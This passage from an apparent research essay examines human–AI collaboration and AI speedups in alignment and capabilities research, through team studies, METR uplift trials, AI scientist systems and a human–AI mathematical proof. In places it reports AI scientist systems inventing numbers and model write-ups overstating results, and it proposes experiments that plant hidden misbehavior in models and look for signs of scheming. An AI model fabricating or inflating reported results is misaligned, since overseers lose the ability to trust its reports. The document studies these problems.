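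Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out how it affects teams as AI improves. In their model, the person and the AI each average some number of clues about an uncertain quantity. Let τ_H be the amount of information the person's clues contain, τ_A the amount in the AI's, and τ_0 the amount available before anyone looks at a clue. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The expected squared errors are then

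person alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ_0 + τ_A)

team: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The first term for the team is the error it would make if none of the clues overlapped. The second is the error the overlap adds, both because the AI contributes less new information and because the person counts the shared clues twice.

The table applies these formulas with τ_0 and τ_H both set to 1, so the AI's strength is a multiple of the person's.

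| Overlap | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI strength below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 60% | AI strength below 0.4 | Between 0.4 and 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 80% | AI strength below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is low, even a weak AI helps, and the team stays ahead until the AI is much stronger than the person. At 60% overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, because the harm from double counting is greater than the value of the few new clues. With these values, the team is never best when the overlap is above 75%. At 80%, for example, the person does best alone until the AI catches up, and after that the AI does best alone.

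In this model, the person is useless because of the mistake. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would always gain from the AI's advice, and would always improve on the AI's answer if they had at least one clue the AI lacked. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people using AI in any field where people don't get better at using it.

That conclusion assumes the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because a better AI draws more clues from the same pool. This assumption may not hold in research, where either partner can run an experiment and produce evidence the other has never seen. The model also covers only two partners answering one question. It applies best to the judgment steps of an alignment project, such as when a researcher and an AI interpret the same results. If the researcher treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation,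 the team will be too confident, just as it would be if it counted ten papers that share an assumption as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### Where people chose better without AI

Research also requires coming up with ideas and picking the best one. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) studied both steps at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, 791 employees spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The experimenters randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the results without knowing who had used AI.

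| Group | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Adding a second person hardly changed the average result, but it may have helped produce exceptional ideas. About 15% of the solutions from pairs with AI were in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of those from people working alone without it.

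The experiment had no AI-only group, so it shows augmentation but can't test for synergy. The AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the solutions, and it might have done nearly as well alone.

The evidence for human judgment comes from earlier in the day, when each person or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for the groups with AI and 20% for random choice. The groups with AI still ended up with better ideas, because the AI had improved all five. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have been too agreeable, or that people understood ideas less deeply when they hadn't developed them alone. If so, a research team might do best by generating ideas with AI and then having people discuss them without it, but no group in the experiment did this.

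AI help also failed to improve judgment in a study of research checking. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results without AI, with its help, or by only guiding an AI that did the work. In the published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), AI help brought no measurable advantage, and teams with it caught fewer major errors than teams without it. This happened even though people were the stronger partner, a condition that usually led to synergy in the 2024 review. However, the models are at least two years old, and a current one would probably catch more of the errors.

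### The conditions for synergy in alignment research

A human–AI team can outperform both humans and AI working alone if its members make different errors, know whom to trust on which task, and gain more from working together than they lose in coordination. Alignment research meets these conditions unevenly.

There is good evidence that people and AI make different errors on many safety questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a test of 3,957 questions in six safety-relevant areas. AI alone answered 65.3% correctly, and groups of people correctly answered another 12.7% that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or the people would therefore have scored 78.0%. Pairing an AI with people also offered more potential than pairing two AI models.

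A human and an AI who make different errors are especially valuable as a team when they are looking for something rare. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one raises an alarm, the chance of disease is 6.5%, but if both do independently, it is 83%. A researcher and an AI looking for rare signs of scheming could gain as much, provided they don't both rely on the same misleading clue.

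This condition is least certain to hold for an overall safety assessment. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about the effects of training AI to satisfy human reviewers, the AI might be wrong mainly where people are wrong too.

Even when people and AI make different errors, it is hard to tell which answer to trust. None of the methods in the safety test consistently captured the potential gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported an earlier test in which people could have corrected the AI on 8.9% of questions, but combining human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The method relied on the AI's confidence to decide when to ask a person, and the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

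Averaging the answers avoids this choice, but it works only in some fields. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining people and AI outperformed people alone and AI alone on more than 2,100 medical cases. But *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a tournament for predicting the success of new companies, averaging the best person's forecasts with the best model's did no better than using the model's alone.

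People may learn when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves if they find out the correct answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 included experiments that gave participants this feedback. When the AI explained its answers, teams that got feedback did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the human or AI alone, and teams that didn't get it did 0.31 worse. The gain could be due to chance, and none of the studies directly tested the effect of feedback. But if feedback caused the difference, the average experiment understates how well teams can do.

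Alignment researchers get plenty of feedback on whether a person or the AI was right on tasks with clear measures of success, but almost none on safety assessments. So they can learn whom to trust to carry out tasks much more easily than whom to trust on safety judgments, which are what people are supposed to contribute to a mixed team.

A team can avoid some of this difficulty by dividing work by type of task instead of deciding case by case. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) explains that effective human teams do this by learning who knows what. But an AI's weaknesses can change with every new model, so a team may have only months to learn them.

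The effort of coordinating people and AI seems manageable for now. If Greenblatt is right that about 15 minutes of tips a day would help an AI a lot, people can contribute to straightforward projects in little time. It takes them much longer to read enough of the work to form their own opinion of it, and they need that opinion to avoid counting the AI's evidence twice.

Synergy is also neither necessary nor sufficient for the strong claim. If a developer can't trust an AI to assess its successor without supervision, using AI alone isn't an option, and a team is useful as long as it outperforms people alone. But if people detect 60% of unsafe systems, AI detects 70% and the team detects 80%, the team has synergy and still approves one unsafe system in five.

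### An experiment on safety assessments

The most useful test would have teams do the task the bootstrapping loop depends on. Experimenters could train a set of models, plant hidden misbehavior in half of them, and ask each team to estimate the probability that a given model is safe. The experimenters would know the right answers, so they could score the estimates without relying on anyone's judgment of their quality.

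Such an experiment would need four groups: researchers alone, AI alone, researchers working with AI however they liked, and researchers working with AI under a fixed division of tasks. In the last group, for example, people might choose the tests and interpret the results while AI ran them. All four groups would have the same budget, so the AI-only group could spend on computing what the others spent on salaries. Half of the teams with people could learn the right answer after each assessment, to test whether feedback helps.

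The main obstacle is the amount of researchers' time required. The experiment would need about 128 independent assessments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, the size of the average loss in the 2026 update. If each assessment took one researcher a week, the three groups with people would need more than seven researcher-years in total. Giving every group the same models to assess would reduce that time, but experimenters would have to repeat at least part of the work as AI improved.

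The results would help decide between the views about mixed teams. If the teams with a fixed division of tasks clearly beat both researchers alone and AI alone, people would be covering gaps in the AI's abilities. If AI alone did best, the period when mixed teams do best would already be ending for this task. If all four groups confidently approved the same unsafe models, that would be evidence that human judgment can't fill the gap.

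## How much AI speeds up expert developers and scientists

People can do better work with AI and still save very little time. Estimates of how much AI speeds up experts range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speedup, partly because "speedup" can mean three things. *Task speed* is how much faster someone finishes a task, such as fixing a bug. *Labor uplift* is how much faster a researcher does their whole job, including meetings, reading and thinking. *Speed of progress* is how much faster a company or field gets better results.

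Cotra compares a 10x labor uplift to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This uplift is worth more than nine extra colleagues, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person.

### How 4x on coding can become 1.15x overall

Suppose AI makes coding four times as fast, and coding takes up half of a researcher's time. By Amdahl's law, the researcher works only 1.6 times as fast overall, because the other half of the job takes as long as before.

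Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If a company has 1.6 times the labor but the same computing power for research, its algorithms and training methods improve about 1.3 times as fast. If half of all progress in AI capabilities comes from larger training runs, and that half doesn't speed up, overall progress is about 15% faster.

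| What gets faster | Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Assumed | 4x |
| The researcher's whole job | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) | 1.6x |
| Software progress | 1.6^0.55 | 1.3x |
| Overall progress in AI capabilities | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3 | 1.15x |

If AI made a researcher's whole job four times as fast, software progress would be 2.1 times as fast and overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. So a claim of "4x" is hard to interpret without knowing what got faster.

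The example assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They might gain more by changing that mix, for instance by running a quick experiment instead of arguing all afternoon about what it would show.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Results from a second trial, which began that August, leaned toward a speedup, and the tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The first trial still matters because the developers badly misjudged how much AI had helped them.

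*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR that aimed to avoid two weaknesses of earlier research. Some studies used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, and others counted lines of code or code changes, which can increase without any more work getting done. In METR's trial, 16 developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

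The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. For tasks done with AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

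Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result and found evidence that five contributed. Many were specific to the setting, so the result didn't mean AI was useless to other developers or for other projects.

In the second trial, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The table also shows each change in time as an uplift, where a value below 1x is a slowdown.

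| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, developers' own estimate | −20% | | 1.25x |
| 2025 trial, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

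One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours with or without AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial finds no speedup. But all ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9x.

The time records also became less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown and began redesigning the study.

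### What people report about their own work

Surveys can include people who would refuse to give up AI for an experiment, but the 2025 trial found a gap between perceived and actual speedups, which is a good reason to be careful with their answers. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked how much AI increased the value of people's work. Respondents estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew about the gap found in the trial.

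AI can increase the speed of work far more than its value. Suppose a researcher spends a day on an analysis while AI makes ten extra charts in the background that would have taken two days by hand. The researcher has done three days' work in one, a 3x gain in speed, but if the charts make the work only 10% more useful, the gain in value is 1.1x. The same problem affects estimates of uplift based on records of AI use. METR's *Notes* describe one such estimate, which used 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from METR's technical staff to set an upper limit on the gain.

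In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much higher figure. Its staff estimated how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if this figure applied to the whole job, the AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed without AI. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

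METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Another approach is to count output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as before. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

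METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a labor uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. For example, suppose researchers split their time equally between coding and other work, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. Eight times as much code then multiplies their total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding takes only a third of their time, the multiplier is the cube root of 8, or 2.

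The more that other work limits research, the harder it is to explain why researchers would produce eight times as much code. Suppose every finding needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, and researchers spent half their time on each. Even if AI made coding instant, they could only double their findings, so they would need only twice as much code. Either other work limits research less than this, or much of the extra code contributes little. Kwa assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, which is the weakest part of the argument, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

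### The pace of progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October, working the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

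The main public evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, and dated them by when most employees could use them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Those models matter because a company may use a better model internally for some time before outsiders see any change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

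The 95% interval for the 1.9x figure is 1.5x to 2.8x, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3x or 3x wouldn't be surprising.

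That is far more than some experts had predicted. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year. The higher figure makes large labor uplifts more plausible than they seemed in April, though it doesn't prove that the 4x survey answer was correct at the time.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, that would mean it would still be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

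Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence it saw was open to several interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

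*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against the weakest-link view, but it is one of the findings that readers have to take on trust.

Small differences in these estimates can have practical consequences. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic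 risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

### How tight the bottlenecks can be

METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic saw only "signs of life" that it might soon. If AI still caused most of a doubling in the speed of progress, large gains have arrived well before full automation, as the complementarity model predicts.

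Running the earlier calculation backward shows how much labor uplift this requires. The table is based on the assumptions that software accounts for half of progress, that extra research effort caused all of the acceleration, and that new ideas are no harder to find than before. The last two columns differ in whether computing power for research grew at its old rate or by the same extra factor as labor.

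| Speed of progress | Software progress | Labor uplift if compute grew at its old rate | Labor uplift if compute grew with labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 2.9x | 1.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 7.4x | 3x |
| 3x | 5x | 19x | 5x |

Under Amdahl's law, a labor uplift of 7.4x is possible only if the work AI doesn't speed up took at most 14% of researchers' original time. Faster coding alone couldn't produce that uplift for someone who spends half the day on other things. Either AI is also speeding up much of the reading, planning and interpretation, or researchers have found ways to do less of it. At the low end of METR's range, the work AI doesn't speed up could have taken over 40% of their original time, so it could be a serious bottleneck.

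The last column reflects an objection from Tadepalli. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong reason to buy more computing power to run more experiments. When Tadepalli includes this effect, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but research also uses computing power for many experiments that never become a finished model.

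Some of that extra compute may be an effect of AI, since Anthropic would have had less use for it if its researchers had been slower. Even so, an alignment team that gets the same AI without extra compute shouldn't expect the same speedup.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the acceleration rules out the strongest bottleneck views that economists have defended, because extra labor has roughly doubled progress without running into a shortage of compute. If σ were 0.3 and labor and compute were equally important, extra labor alone could make software progress at most 1.35 times as fast, well below what a doubling of overall progress seems to require. But if compute grew too, progress could double even with a low σ, so Tadepalli's objection also weakens this argument.

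Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later. He also thinks part of the speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If so, the labor uplifts in the table are too high.

The evidence therefore fits a moderate weakest-link model at least as well as it fits the idea that bottlenecks hardly matter. AI can speed up a lot of capabilities research before it can do all of it, and the remaining human work may still limit the speedup to a level that nobody has reached yet.

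### Scientists and alignment researchers

AI companies can measure progress on well-specified tasks more easily than most scientists can. Much laboratory work also happens away from a computer. If analysis and writing take 30% of a biologist's time, making them instantaneous would speed up the job by only 1.4x, unless better analysis also reduced the number of experiments. Becker and colleagues describe the results of earlier studies of AI help with tasks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as mixed, while studies in some other non-software fields found substantial productivity gains.

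For alignment researchers, the direct estimates are mostly personal judgments. The managers' answers in Leike's poll implied an uplift of 1.1x to 1.3x, and the interpretability researcher later estimated 1.5x to 2x. Both are much lower than the 10x that Cotra infers for Anthropic's capabilities researchers. But the poll is a year older than her estimate, and Leike asked managers what they would give up to keep their tools, so the numbers don't measure how far alignment has fallen behind.

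Alignment research might even gain more from a given labor uplift if its experiments need little computing power. Each attempt in the deception project needed so little that a shortage was less likely to hold it back than to hold back a project that requires a large training run. The harder problem is achieving a high labor uplift when so much of the work is deciding what the results mean.

METR has tried a new kind of trial that could help measure how much AI speeds up experts. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone used AI, but METR randomly assigned participants to the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

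Nobody had to work without AI, so this design avoids the main reason that developers left the earlier trial. Because everyone has the same task, participants also can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. However, METR measured the gain from using a newer model, not the total gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast, but someone would still have to measure the speedup from Opus 4.6. The pilot's task was also crisp, since anyone can check the result by timing a script.

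The same design could work for research judgment. Participants might see how twenty proposed fixes for deception performed on a small model and predict which would also work on a larger one. The experimenters could then run the fixes on the larger model to score the predictions, and compare how long each group took to reach the same accuracy. If each new model made people much faster at improving scripts but hardly any faster at making these predictions, the weakest-link model would describe alignment research better. If both sped up, AI would be helping with the judgment as well.

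A trial like this still couldn't show how much of its AI labor and computing power a company gives to alignment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

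## Whether human steering improves AI scientist systems

An *AI scientist system* is software that takes a research project from an idea to a finished paper, usually by giving several AI agents different jobs. It can run on its own once started, or pause for a person to correct its course. Researchers can run the same system with and without human direction and compare the papers. Few have done this, and their comparisons are small.

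### From an idea to a paper

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 23 stages. A person supplies an idea, and the system turns it into a specific goal and searches the literature for gaps. Three agents then debate what to test. An "innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "pragmatist" checks whether they fit the available time and hardware, and a "contrarian" looks for weaknesses. A fourth agent narrows the debate to two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

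Other agents design the experiment, write the code and run it. If it fails, the system repairs it or goes back to look for new hypotheses. Three more agents debate the results, and the system then drafts a paper, reviews and revises it, and checks that every citation exists.

| Step | What the AI does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Turns an idea into a specific goal | Supply the idea |
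| Literature | Finds and summarizes earlier papers | Add missing papers and remove irrelevant ones |
| Hypotheses | Proposes, criticizes and ranks them | Narrow them or suggest others |
| Experiment design | Chooses data, methods and comparisons | Check that the experiment is feasible and could answer the question |
| Experiments | Writes, runs and repairs the code | Ask for another attempt |
| Results | Interprets them | Challenge conclusions that go too far |
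| Paper | Writes, reviews and revises it | Decide whether it is good enough |

The system also keeps a register of every number its experiments produce, and it rejects a draft if its results contain any other number. When Liu and colleagues switched this check off, the number of acceptable papers rose from three out of ten to five out of ten. But three of those five contained invented numbers, so a paper's score can be a poor guide to whether its results are real.

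### Agent Laboratory with and without a co-pilot

In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of running their system. In autonomous mode, people supplied only the research question. In co-pilot mode, a researcher reviewed the work after each step and either approved it or sent it back with notes, for example to include a technique the agents had left out. Outside researchers then graded the papers by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

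| Measure | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Soundness, out of 4 | 1.9 | 2.38 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| Contribution, out of 4 | 2.1 | 2.13 |

Steering made the AI's papers more solid but no more important. Papers written with and without steering both scored well below the average accepted NeurIPS paper, which got 5.85. These results are therefore no evidence that people steering the AI did better than good researchers working without it.

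The two groups weren't well matched. The autonomous papers came from three different models and covered five set questions, while the co-pilot papers mostly used one model, o1-mini, and half of them were on topics the researchers chose themselves. Comparing only o1-mini papers on the set questions gives 3.8 without steering and 4.5 with it, a slightly larger gain. But that leaves five papers on one side and perhaps four on the other. (All the researchers' average ratings are multiples of a quarter, which suggests there were only four researchers.)

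The researchers were less impressed than the graders. They found it hard to make the agents do exactly what they had in mind, and they rated the tool less useful than did other researchers who had only read papers it wrote without human help. The agents used 2024 models, and current ones probably follow instructions much better.

The gap between AI and human reviewers' scores still matters for newer studies. AI reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1, which would have put them above the typical accepted paper, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

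### Seven amounts of steering

In a more detailed comparison, Liu and colleagues ran their system on each of ten machine learning topics, such as how to tune a common type of model, under seven schedules of human guidance. They counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Schedule | Where guidance came in | Valid papers from ten topics | Average quality | Acceptable papers |
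|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | 3 fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 important decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which gives 87.5% for CoPilot and 25% for Full-Auto. The table shows acceptance as a share of all runs, including failed ones, because people who start projects also care about the ones that fail. This lowers the rates to 70% and 20%.

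Guidance before and after the experiments fixed different problems. On one topic, the original plan had 240 experimental conditions, too many for the budget, and early guidance cut it to 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its results, but it couldn't help when the experiments had produced nothing to write about. CoPilot included both early and late guidance.

A project on cross-validation shows how the two worked together. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the available data for testing. The system was supposed to compare several cross-validation methods on small datasets, but in the unsteered run all eight showed exactly zero bias and zero variance, so there was nothing to compare. An automatic check flagged the problem, but the run continued. The system's paper passed the test for invented numbers because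 the zeros were real measurements.

In the CoPilot run, the system had guidance to make sure the methods gave different results, the slowest one fitted the time budget, and the paper claimed nothing beyond the logs. This run produced a usable comparison of nine methods. The system's own quality check gave the resulting paper 8 out of 10, compared with 4 for the unsteered paper.

Anyone who glanced at a column of zeros would know something had gone wrong. Human–AI teams are most useful in cases like this, because a few seconds of human judgment can save a project the AI has spent hours on.

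However, the "human" guidance in the experiment came from a script, and no people took part. A script doesn't get tired or overlook the zeros, and its writers may have written it knowing how unsteered runs tended to fail. The experiment shows that good advice at the right moments helps a lot, but not how often a busy researcher would give that advice.

The poor result for Step-by-Step is also puzzling. Its papers scored about two points lower than CoPilot's, even though it apparently included the same guidance at the six important decisions and mostly added approvals elsewhere. Liu and colleagues think the approvals added noise. But it is hard to see how approvals could lower the scores so much, since an approval only tells the system to carry on, as it would have done anyway.

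Luck may explain part of the gap. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues ran the unsteered system three times on each topic and kept the best paper, which raised average quality to 5.62 from 4.03 for single runs. They advise against comparing the two experiments directly, but the second gives a rough guide to how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.6 points from picking the best of three implies a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.9 points. An average over eight papers would have a standard error of about 0.7. Differences of a point or less between schedules therefore mean little, but CoPilot's lead of 3.2 points over Full-Auto is probably real.

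Steering made much less difference on a larger set of 25 topics, where AI reviewers scored only the experiments and their analysis. CoPilot got 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. About four-fifths of this gain came from better analysis of the results. The code was nearly as good without guidance, as one would expect if AI is strong at execution and weaker at research judgment.

### Research without anyone steering

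The study by Kirgis and colleagues shows in more detail where that judgment was missing. Agents in the study tackled the questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from what a model for tabular data can handle reliably.

Both agents started well. The original researchers liked the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, got some encouraging results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two.

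The second agent tested its ideas on small datasets and dropped each one that failed. In its final paper, it argued that nothing inside the model could serve as a useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who worked on the original paper, called the jump from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "highly non-scientific".

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and abandoned ideas after weak tests, so they ended up with their least interesting ones. These projects needed someone to point out that an idea was still good and the test was bad, though people often describe the role of human taste as rejecting bad leads.

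The agents also needed someone to say which criticisms mattered. AI reviewers had already found many of the faults that the human graders later complained about, such as hand-picked examples. But the reviews mixed fatal problems with minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They also trusted the most lenient review tool too much, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times but never gave scientific direction. They fixed a software bug, asked for clearer writing, and gave the agents an extra day after both submitted papers that they had rated below the acceptance standard in their own reviews. The extra time alone didn't save either project. The agent studying personas used some of it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

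Experts didn't fully anticipate this pattern. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, which didn't happen. The same group gave a paper a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance, mostly because they correctly expected the agents to show poor judgment and little creativity.

Epoch AI's October test, in which models had to match a recent human training technique, also had no human steering. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tended instead to replace marketable claims with negative findings, and there was no sign that they misrepresented their data. A person supervising such systems would have to watch for both overstated claims and ideas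 the AI dropped too soon.

Both studies show what goes wrong when agents work alone, but not whether steering would have fixed it. A follow-up study could give a second agent the same question and budget, and an expert who comments for 15 minutes a day. The expert couldn't be one of the original researchers, since they know what worked, and the graders shouldn't know which paper had human help.

### How Levent Alpöge guided Claude

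A much more impressive example of human steering comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. The work started from an easier version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov had proved that version using multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial equals zero at the same point. Mathematicians can find multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but they can't differentiate a whole number in the same way.

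Alpöge thought of combining two quite different techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right counterpart to that setting in the real problem. This led the pair to consider a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating multiplicity. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge picked this suggestion from tens of such moments as one that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he said that Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

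Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, but the length of the chain was Claude's idea, so the work did not divide simply into human judgment and AI execution. Alpöge's contribution was largest at the beginning and shrank as the work became more definite. His timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement of a related result on October 6 to the finished proof of a more general hypothesis on November 16, so the change took less than six weeks.

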